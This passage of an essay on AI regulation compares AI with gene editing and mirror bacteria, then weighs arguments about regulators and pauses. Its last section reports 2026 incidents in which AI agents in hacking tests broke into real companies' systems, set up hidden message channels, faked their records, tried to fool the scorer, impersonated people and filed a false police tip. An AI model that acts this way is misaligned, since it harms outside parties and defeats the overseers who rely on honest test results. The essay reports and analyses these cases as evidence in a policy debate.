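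### Children with edited genes

In 2012 biologists found they could use a bacterial system called CRISPR to change DNA cheaply and precisely. By 2015 some were calling for a moratorium on its use in embryos that would become children. They distinguished this from editing a sick patient's cells because the children can't consent and would pass the changes on to their descendants. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) treated their call as a possible new Asilomar.

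In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to protect them from HIV. A third child was born the next year. The edits didn't match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and ordinary fertility treatment could have kept the virus from the children. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. They proposed a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide whether to allow the practice if it gave notice and held a public debate. Laboratory research on embryos and gene editing to treat patients would continue. David Baltimore, who had helped Berg organise the 1975 Asilomar conference,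 thought a moratorium too rigid.

Five years later, in May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies made a stricter demand, calling for a ten-year moratorium. They did so partly because of laboratory evidence of harm. In 2020, for example, researchers in New York found that cutting the DNA of human embryos with CRISPR could make their cells lose a whole chromosome. Embryo screening also lets most couples avoid passing on a disease, so few need editing. As Cobb notes, the practice is illegal in most countries.

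Experiments also can't settle every objection. Grace mentions that scientists tried to repeat Asilomar for stem cells and failed, because the dispute wasn't about a scientific question. Similarly, a mouse study can show that an edit is safe, but not whether parents should choose their children's traits.

Several American companies now want to create gene-edited babies anyway. Manhattan Genomics says it hopes to prevent inherited disease. Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers who include Sam Altman, and says it won't try to start a pregnancy unless research shows that editing is safe. Bootstrap Bio has also talked about enhancing healthy children. But every year since 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration even to consider an application to do this.

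This is awkward for AI safety advocates who favour genetic enhancement, as many readers of LessWrong do. They want to end a halt that experts in the field support, while asking for one that many AI experts reject. They can defend holding both positions with a rule about scale. A mistake in an edited embryo would be terrible for one family, but it would spread slowly, because a generation takes more than twenty years, so doctors would have time to notice it and stop. The argument would be weaker for an edit that clinics had already sold to millions of people.

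### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would have every part reversed.

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and many of their defences would not work against mirror bacteria, which might therefore infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't control them either, and they could live on simple nutrients whose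 molecules are identical to their mirror images. The scientists thought building such a cell was at least a decade away, and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could look for mistakes.

These scientists were not opponents of biotechnology. One was Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome and then built a bacterium with a synthetic genome. Others, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to create mirror cells but stopped. The group asked funders not to support the creation of mirror cells unless somebody could show that it was safe, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

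So far the warning has held up, and support for it has grown. In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, about 300 people gathered at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reports that they broadly agreed on red lines for mirror life and biological weapons. It calls mirror life an easy target, because the danger is years away and no senior official had already defended the research. Later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the threats it considers in setting its Doomsday Clock, and complained that the world still had no plan for it.

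Scientists disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that assembles proteins. It would make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be one of the biggest steps towards a living mirror cell. At a conference in Manchester in September 2025, some researchers wanted to stop before building one, while others feared that this would mean giving up useful medicine to avoid a distant risk. Advocates who want to keep AI tools but stop superintelligence face the same difficulty, since better tools are also steps towards superintelligence.

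Unlike the scientists of 1974, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria can't settle the matter by testing the organism they fear, because building one would create the danger. They can still test parts of the argument, for instance by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. The halt also does little harm for now, because nobody sells mirror bacteria and hardly anyone has a career that depends on them.

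### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have borrowed both the idea and the name of the Asilomar meeting. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published a set of principles for AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise presents the 1975 meeting as proof that risky research can proceed under careful controls, with decades of progress and no documented harm to public health. But if the bacteria were never dangerous, the lack of documented harm is little evidence that the controls worked. Grace found that the weakened strain was hardier than its makers believed.

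Others think Asilomar set a bad example. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the AI conference copied its faults, including the invitation-only guest list. *Taking responsibility*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their freedom for a while but eventually led to distrust. Cambridge's experience supports this criticism. A review board of ordinary residents reached much the same conclusion as the experts, and the city's rules lasted longer because people who lived near the laboratories had helped to write them.

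A pause would also be harder to arrange today. In 1974 nearly everyone who could splice genes worked at a university and depended on public money. Shortly before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on the technique. He wrote in 2008 that scientists have to act early, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research. Quartz points out that a few powerful and secretive companies already dominate AI. Cobb thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until the damage becomes overwhelming. That seems too gloomy, since governments regulated cars and cigarettes long after both had become big business. But they needed laws to do it, and a voluntary agreement among rivals with billions at stake would probably not last as long as the seven-month pause on gene splicing.

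When Grace compared AI with recombinant DNA in 2015, the biggest differences were that few leading AI researchers were worried and that the danger from AI seemed at least fifteen years away. Neither is true any longer. Hinton and other founders of the field have issued warnings, and some companies expect AI to automate much of their own research within a few years.

Experiments can show less about AI than they could about recombinant DNA. Rowe and Martin could test the risk by feeding bacteria to mice, because a small test showed what a large release would do and bacteria behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. Some questions about AI can be tested nearly as well. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice plan an attack, and they can leave dangerous biology out of its training data, much as biologists bred bacteria that couldn't survive outdoors. But these tests mostly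 measure ability, so they can't settle Yudkowsky's worry that a weaker system behaves well only because it can't escape.

Containment also helps less when a single escape would be catastrophic. In Grace's example, dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better precautions halve that rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by only about a month.

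A law that paused AI could still state the conditions for resuming, as Berg's letter did. For a model that might help to make a pathogen, the law could specify a test and a required score. Nobody has yet designed such a test for a superintelligence, so legislators would have to fund research to develop one during the pause or risk the endless pause that Hanson predicts.

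## Whether distrust of regulators should extend to AI

At a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, senators and witnesses cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples for AI regulation, according to Reason. Many advocates who want AI regulated and most other technologies left alone have complained for years that the FDA keeps useful drugs from patients and that the nuclear regulator helped make reactors too expensive to build. If they are right about those agencies, they need a reason to expect an AI regulator to do better.

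Public choice theory explains why the pattern might repeat even if the new agency hired excellent people. Like the officials who tightened the rules for reactors, its staff would take the blame for disasters they allowed but not for benefits they held back.

### The case against an AI regulator

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk, but denies that this is enough to justify government control. Tabarrok argues that most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it, as with public debt and climate change. They do gain from having better weapons than their rivals, and from doing favours for well-organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

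He therefore expects governments to treat AI as they treated nuclear technology, when they restricted power stations but raced to build bombs. Regulators would slow down civilian AI while armies bought autonomous drones and police forces bought surveillance tools. Progress might be slower overall, but the most dangerous uses would advance faster than the harmless ones.

Tabarrok also thinks a successful campaign could backfire. The environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, including the National Environmental Policy Act. He says oil, gas and highways now have exemptions from that law that wind farms, solar farms and high-speed rail lack. Something similar had begun to happen at the Senate hearing, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may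 have meant the effect on jobs.

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, opposes any regulation of AI in advance. He argues that AI regulation, not AI itself, threatens democracy, according to the summary of his essay in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. He would wait until people know from experience what AI does and what harm it causes, as Sooran explains in *Cochrane's Law*. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who reprinted the essay's conclusion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, found it interesting but was somewhat more worried than Cochrane.

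In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane argues that anyone who proposes a rule should first identify a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it without causing a worse government failure. He especially opposes an agency that would approve models before release. He expects it to start by asking any new model who really won the 2020 election, and to become a censor because chatbots spread knowledge between people.

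The danger of censorship is a strong objection to rules about what a model may say, but a much weaker one to rules requiring companies to protect their models from theft or to report a model's attempt to escape.

Cochrane also remarks that early aeroplanes were dangerous and that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. Congress did wait until 1926 to regulate civil aviation, which was reasonable when each crash killed only a few people. By then the industry wanted rules because crashes were frightening customers away.

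One of Tabarrok's readers asked why anyone should trust companies instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets make owners think ahead. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good answer for damage that lowers the value of the owner's property, but a company that risks other people's lives can lose no more than it is worth.

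### When delay is the aim

Some libertarians share most of this distrust of regulators and still want AI regulated. They argue that government fails in a predictable way, since its rules usually make research and business more expensive. Libertarians normally object to this because they want growth, but someone who expects a technology to kill everyone within ten years has no reason to object. She doesn't need officials to understand misalignment, because she only wants them to give researchers time to solve it.

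Scott Alexander has described the same pattern, in which regulators usually prevent the harm they are supposed to prevent but also prevent a lot of good. Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, the only meltdown at an American power reactor has been at Three Mile Island, but utilities have finished hardly any reactors first proposed after that year. Most drugs on the American market are safe and fairly effective, but there are too few of them. Alexander finds the prospect of similar AI regulation depressing if the worst AI can do is send more spam, but thinks it may be worth accepting if AI might destroy the world.

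Someone who favours most new technologies can consistently ask for AI to be regulated, even if she still distrusts regulators. She can believe that regulators are slow and too cautious, and conclude that this makes them bad for medicine and good for superintelligence.

Matthew Lowenstein took the reasoning to its limit in 2022, when he argued that AI safety advocates should lobby for the stupidest possible rules, with vague wording and favours for every special interest. Companies would have less time to build superintelligence if they spent a day a week in compliance meetings. He accepted that this might delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but he thought the effort to align AI had failed, and guessed that a sufficiently arbitrary bureaucracy would stop AGI indefinitely in at least 5 percent of possible futures.

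Lowenstein is consistent, but his plan would probably not achieve its aim. Google DeepMind can afford the lawyers it needs, but readers feared that a small group such as MIRI could not, so the rules would stop the safety research and barely slow the companies. And if the public learned that advocates had asked for bad rules on purpose, it would have good reason to ignore them when they proposed good ones.

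Regulators can also be too lenient. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could easily end up in a similar position. It would oversee a few large companies that know far more about the technology than its staff do, and its government would want those companies to beat foreign rivals.

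Delay also helps little unless researchers use the time. Matthew Barnett argues that the amount of good research matters more than the number of years. He would rather have 10 million people work on alignment for 30 years than 10 people for 3,000 years. The first plan provides 300 million person-years of work and the second 30,000. If governments had halted chip production for a year in 2003, he says, AI would have arrived a year later and alignment research would have gained almost nothing. So the reply is strongest for delays that come when researchers have advanced systems to study, and weakest for a general slowdown that begins long before then.

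### Thomas's example

A person can think that regulation would make AI safer and still reasonably oppose it. Drake Thomas has given a numerical example. Suppose that without government intervention there is a 90 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 10 percent chance that things go well under the leadership of some technology executive. Intervention delays AI by ten years and doubles the chance of alignment to 20 percent. But if somebody does align an AI under government control, there is a 75 percent chance that the result is an authoritarian dystopia. The chance of a good outcome is then

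0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5 percent

Intervention has halved it, although it made extinction less likely.

The conclusion depends on every number in the example. If intervention gives a 20 percent chance of alignment, it is better as long as the risk of authoritarian rule is below 50 percent. If that risk stays at 75 percent, intervention has to raise the chance of alignment above 40 percent. The example also assumes that a company that aligned a superintelligence would never use it to seize power. If the chance of that were above 50 percent, intervention would be better even with Thomas's other numbers.

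| Assumptions | Good outcome without intervention | Good outcome with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas's numbers | 10% | 5% |
| Risk of authoritarian rule is 40%, not 75% | 10% | 12% |
| Intervention raises the chance of alignment to 50%, not 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Without intervention, 60% of aligned AIs lead to tyranny by a company | 4% | 5% |

The calculation also gives a dystopia no more value than extinction. If life under it had more than a third of the value of a good future, intervention would be better, because the extra survivors would outweigh the lost freedom. People disagree deeply about how much such a life is worth. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, one reader said that extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Another, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI itself makes totalitarianism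 more likely.

Pessimists sometimes argue that they have little to lose. If the chance of survival without regulation is only 1 percent, a policy that reduces it to zero nine times out of ten is still worth trying, provided it raises the chance above 10 percent the tenth time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, answered Tabarrok's critics by borrowing the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's argument that people who believe everything is doomed should be especially careful not to break anything, because their best hope is that they are wrong.

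Some numbers show why this matters. Suppose an advocate is 90 percent sure of a gloomy theory on which humanity has a 1 percent chance, and gives the remaining 10 percent to a cheerful theory on which it has an 80 percent chance. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9 percent

Nearly all of that comes from the theory she thinks is false. If a law would triple humanity's chance under the gloomy theory but lower it from 80 to 60 percent under the cheerful one, the overall chance would fall slightly, to 8.7 percent. By her own estimates, she should oppose that law. A pessimist therefore has to consider what a rule would do if the optimists are right.

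### Who would get permission

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Dickinson gives it as one reason the law should not try to keep up with technology, however fast technology moves. Cochrane explains why AI companies might want to be regulated. A company might spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date in about six months, while running the model afterwards costs little. The company has a strong reason to keep out newcomers who would build on its ideas and undercut it, and a demanding licence would exclude many of them.

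Higher barriers to entry could reduce the number of companies building frontier AI, and a race with three competitors is easier to stop than one with thirty. But the remaining companies would be the ones closest to superintelligence. A rule that costs $5 million a year to follow could bankrupt a start-up that sells software to dentists, but it would barely affect a company spending billions on its next model.

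Safety research could suffer in the same way. The short story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes an agency that controls access to large amounts of computing power. It approves requests from big AI companies and the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, but turns down a small team that wants to study how models work inside. The forms suit the large applicants, which have dealt with the government for years, and officials see them as national assets. Real grant offices and planning departments also often favour applicants who know the system.

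Ngo complained that he had seen almost nothing written about how capture might increase the risk of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that he had raised capture many times and considered it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Surgery often goes wrong, but that is a reason to choose the operation carefully.

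Kokotajlo would start with rules that are hard to bend. Companies would have to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that a system has the goals they intended, so that outside experts could spot bad reasons. He likes the idea of a pause partly because it is simple. A rule that allows training after "adequate" tests invites years of lobbying over what counts as adequate, and he fears that such a rule would end up exempting the companies that most need to stop.

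Using simple rules and publishing the regulator's work is a sensible response to the concerns raised by public choice theory. A rule with one clear condition leaves officials less discretion to misuse, and publication lets outsiders check what the agency does. But simple rules are crude, and a limit on computing power would stop a start-up's harmless model along with a dangerous one.

### Pauses that never end

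Hanson says nobody has yet seen a committee that had the power to block a change until it seemed good and then allowed it. There are at least two partial counterexamples. The FDA blocks every new drug until its maker has shown that it works, and approves about 50 a year. The National Institutes of Health restricted gene splicing in 1976 and began to relax the rules two years later.

Barnett sorts past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted and those that became permanent. The first group includes the 1974 pause on gene splicing and the three-year halt, begun in 2014, to American funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He places the bans on human cloning and embryo editing in the second group, along with the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which led to the 1963 treaty. After Fukushima, Germany planned to close its older reactors for three months, but they never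 reopened.

The moratorium on nuclear tests is a doubtful example of a temporary restriction becoming permanent, because it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Negotiators had to start again to get the 1963 treaty, which banned all tests except those underground. Few people regret that the treaty is still in force, so it isn't always a failure when a restriction lasts.

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would use open-ended rules to delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His reason to think that a short pause would drag on was that no known test can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. If a law demanded such proof, companies might be unable to supply it for decades.

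Barnett also expects a long pause to need more force every year. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years, and one estimate, from work on image recognition, is that better methods halve the computing needed for a task every nine months. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, undoing that would take about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years with better chips alone. It would take about two years if methods also kept improving at the estimated pace. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world police state, to stop people training AI on cheap machines or even sharing new methods.

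Those rates come from a world without a ban, and a serious ban would slow both kinds of progress. Alexander thinks a world dictatorship is the wrong thing to worry about, since treaties usually fail because countries ignore them or refuse to sign. He doubts voters would keep supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. If he is right, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to produce tyranny, which reduces the threat to freedom but is bad for anyone relying on the pause to work.

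### One dial for every technology

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered in 2023 why clever people such as Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen were making what he considered very weak arguments about AI. He suggested that they see society as having a single dial for progress, so it can only have more or less of everything, including houses, power stations, drugs and AI. On this view, even a sensible rule about superintelligence does harm, because it strengthens the general feeling that new things need permission.

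Mowshowitz illustrates this with an exchange from March 2020. Hanson wanted to let small groups of volunteers infect themselves with COVID and then isolate. Cowen replied that governments can send only very blunt messages, so in practice the proposal would amount to letting the virus spread.

Mowshowitz thinks there is a lot of truth in this. If he had a dial that sped up everything, he would turn it up nearly all the way, even though that would speed up AI too. But he also remembers that people became more sensible about the risks of surfaces and outdoor gatherings as the pandemic went on, because some people kept insisting on the details. He proposed a trade in which people worried about AI argue more loudly for housing and energy, and their opponents stop making arguments they know to be bad.

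There is little sign so far that AI rules have made other rules stricter. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law, written by Scott Wiener, that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Less than two weeks later the governor signed another law written by Wiener, which allows taller blocks of flats near public transport. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its negotiators agreed the next year to loosen the rules on gene-edited crops. In the United States, AI companies' demand for electricity has become a reason to approve nuclear reactors faster.

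A few years is a short test, because laws can spread slowly. Supporters of the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970 didn't expect opponents of wind farms to use it. AI bills have also multiplied. Reason cited a count of 191 in state legislatures by September 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and most AI bills have nothing to do with extinction. Someone who wants to restrict only superintelligence should expect others to use her arguments to support bills about hiring software, and should be willing to oppose the bad ones.

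### Narrow rules from people who distrust the state

Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, strongly distrusts regulators but still wants a few rules for AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Ball, 2026) he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including any pause or ban and laws against algorithmic discrimination. He would also repeal whole areas of existing law outside AI. His one exception is for rules to prevent catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as devastating cyberattacks or, before long, biological weapons.

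Two of his reasons are that mass death is very bad and that people have governments partly to protect them from it. Another is economic. If someone used an Anthropic model for an attack that did $5 trillion of damage, and the company was worth $800 billion, its owners could pay for at most 16 percent of the harm. They would have too little reason to prevent the rest, which is the kind of market failure that Cochrane asked economists to identify. Nuclear power raised the same problem. In 1957 Congress capped what the owner of an American reactor would have to pay after an accident, because no insurer would cover the full amount. The government also licensed and inspected reactors.

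Ball's remaining reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that national security officials will try to control frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and may keep it from the public altogether. He would rather define a small role for the state before that happens. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the companies, and describes the result with Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

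Here public choice becomes an argument for passing a law early. Tabarrok would probably answer that a narrow law may not stay narrow, and the history of nuclear rules supports him. Private overseers can also be captured. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that proved nearly worthless. Ball's institutions would need funding that the AI companies don't control.

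Some of Ball's former allies called him a turncoat. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* makes a more interesting criticism. Classical liberals want the state to leave companies alone, partly because they fear anyone who tries to redesign society from above. But some people in the AI industry believe they are building a system that could govern the world, so leaving them alone may permit such a redesign. Ball replied that he doesn't expect a single AI to take charge. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade people's lives without their consent and eventually improved them, although a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

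Compact's argument is persuasive if one company gets far ahead of the rest. If many companies compete, nobody is designing the result, and the usual liberal case for leaving them alone is much stronger. So a classical liberal could reasonably want the government to find out which is happening. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, propose something close to this in *Radical Optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now, but would collect better information and build up the ability to regulate competently later. Cochrane's advice to wait for experience also works better if somebody in government can learn from that experience.

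In July 2026, after Ball published his essay, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test. His exception doesn't clearly cover such a case, because he limits it to harm that people do with AI and remains sceptical that an AI would turn against humanity by itself.

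## What recent AI systems show about the claimed differences

Nobody can observe whether AI will kill everyone until it is too late to act, but people can now measure some of the other differences that advocates of regulation claim. These include claims that AI may work around attempts to control it, that it may speed up its own development, and that its makers may not understand it well. People can also check Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that society will adopt AI slowly. An observation supports one view over its rival only if it was more likely under that view, and much of the evidence from 2026 fits both.

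### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act on a computer, read the results and act again. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text. It was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

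To investigate, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the text a model writes while it works through a problem. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

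METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents had needed only four hours to find a method that produced the right answer to any task. But some had read a paper about the test and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in couldn't have improved any agent's score.

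Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had included by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task, and then joined it. One hesitated for this reason but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left. Agents also tried to disguise their own records, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked commands, though the fakes were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

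The investigation had limits. There was so much material that the researchers had AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", read most of it. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it was partly concerned with keeping companies willing to invite investigators in.

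### Other tests in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise that month. It ran seven models through a hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cyberattack filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

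AISI found that its wording sometimes made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. This doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it can't be certain when the agents were treating the outside world as real.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

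The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then took the computers' date of 2026 as proof that the situation was staged. The newest model stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three cases. The company judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

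The rates are hard to compare. AISI found problems in about one run in 12 and Anthropic in one in 23,500, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted many kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, among which it found a fourth incident in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents.

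More disclosures followed in the autumn. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions. In October the company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The Russian-language site AndreyEx reports that about 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the real test. Some posed as Epoch's staff. When the researchers moved the agents to a copy of the site, some noticed and got back to the original. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

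### Carelessness and agency

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks nothing surprising happened at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI connected a model with no guardrails to software built for hacking and told it to hack. In his view, language models often come up with odd plans, so careful companies restrict what the software can carry out, but OpenAI was in too much of a hurry to catch up with Anthropic to do this. He wrote before METR reported, and assumed that the agents were after the answers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Lawfare likewise called OpenAI's apology an advertisement.

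OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Its monitoring software wasn't running on these tests, but if it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents were also less likely to attack infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more, when OpenAI tested them with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

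Most accidents involving agents seem to be more mundane than this one. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 of them offline and reproduced the damage in 96, according to a summary on HeadTopics. In the 62 cases without an attacker, the agent had overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test that shared a database with the live system, or a payment in the wrong units. Reminding the agent of the rules prevented less than half of the harm.

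*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released a program to measure the size of the internet, and a coding mistake made it copy itself until it had disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. Within weeks the government set up an emergency response team, though a working international network took until about 2005. The think tank would rather build such teams for AI than ban experiments. It takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after Three Mile Island that complex systems will fail even under excellent management. Perrow himself wanted to abandon some of those systems, including nuclear power.

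The worm did the same thing on every machine it reached, but OpenAI's agents switched methods when one was blocked. In early July the company's engineers rebuilt the system that agents had been using to communicate, which wiped out their messages, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board by a different method. No reactor or bacterium does this, so the incidents do separate AI from the earlier technologies, at least in a weak form, on the point that Buterin and others care about most. Newport replies that a language model can't have malicious intent, but the argument about agency depends on a system that keeps trying other routes to a goal, with or without malice.

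Carelessness and agency were both necessary for the incidents, so the incidents don't favour one explanation over the other. People are to blame when they fail to contain a system, but how much harm follows depends on the system. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, and that the models had changed. AISI says much the same about its own exercise, in which it kept a level of internet access that had been acceptable for weaker models. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry that precautions that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones.

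It also suggests a way to tell the views apart. If the trouble was mainly carelessness, incidents should become rare once companies use the safeguards they already have. Cutting the rate per agent a hundredfold would be an excellent start, but a company that then ran a hundred times as many agents would have about as many incidents as before. It is too early to know whether incidents will become rare.

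### Speed and self-improvement

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones each model completes. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time a person needs to complete it, and *b* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

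METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The horizon grows 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

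METR has since run short of long tasks, so it could say only that an early version of Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling choice, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

A success rate of one half is also a low standard for most work. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about seven minutes.

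These figures fit both views. Yudkowsky and Buterin expect rapid progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor have always accepted that methods can improve overnight. The two sides differ more over whether AI will speed up AI research, which Anthropic has tried to measure. In September 2026 it announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This figure calls for caution because Claude did the rating. Anthropic also reported that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

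The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people need as long as before for the rest. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

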